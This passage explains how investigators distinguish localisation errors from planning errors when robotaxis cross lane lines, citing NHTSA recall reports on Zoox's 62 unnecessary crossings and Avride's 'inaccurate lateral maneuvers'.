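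When a car crosses a lane line, an outside observer may not be able to tell whether it misjudged its position or chose a bad path. Zoox, another robotaxi company, found 62 unnecessary crossings in its field data in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) attributes them to mislabelled parked vehicles, route changes and attempts to keep junctions clear. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which covers a recall by a third developer, Avride, is less specific. It describes "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which could result from a position error or a planning error. To tell which occurred, investigators need the car's estimated position and protection level from that moment, and enough sensor data to work out where it actually was.
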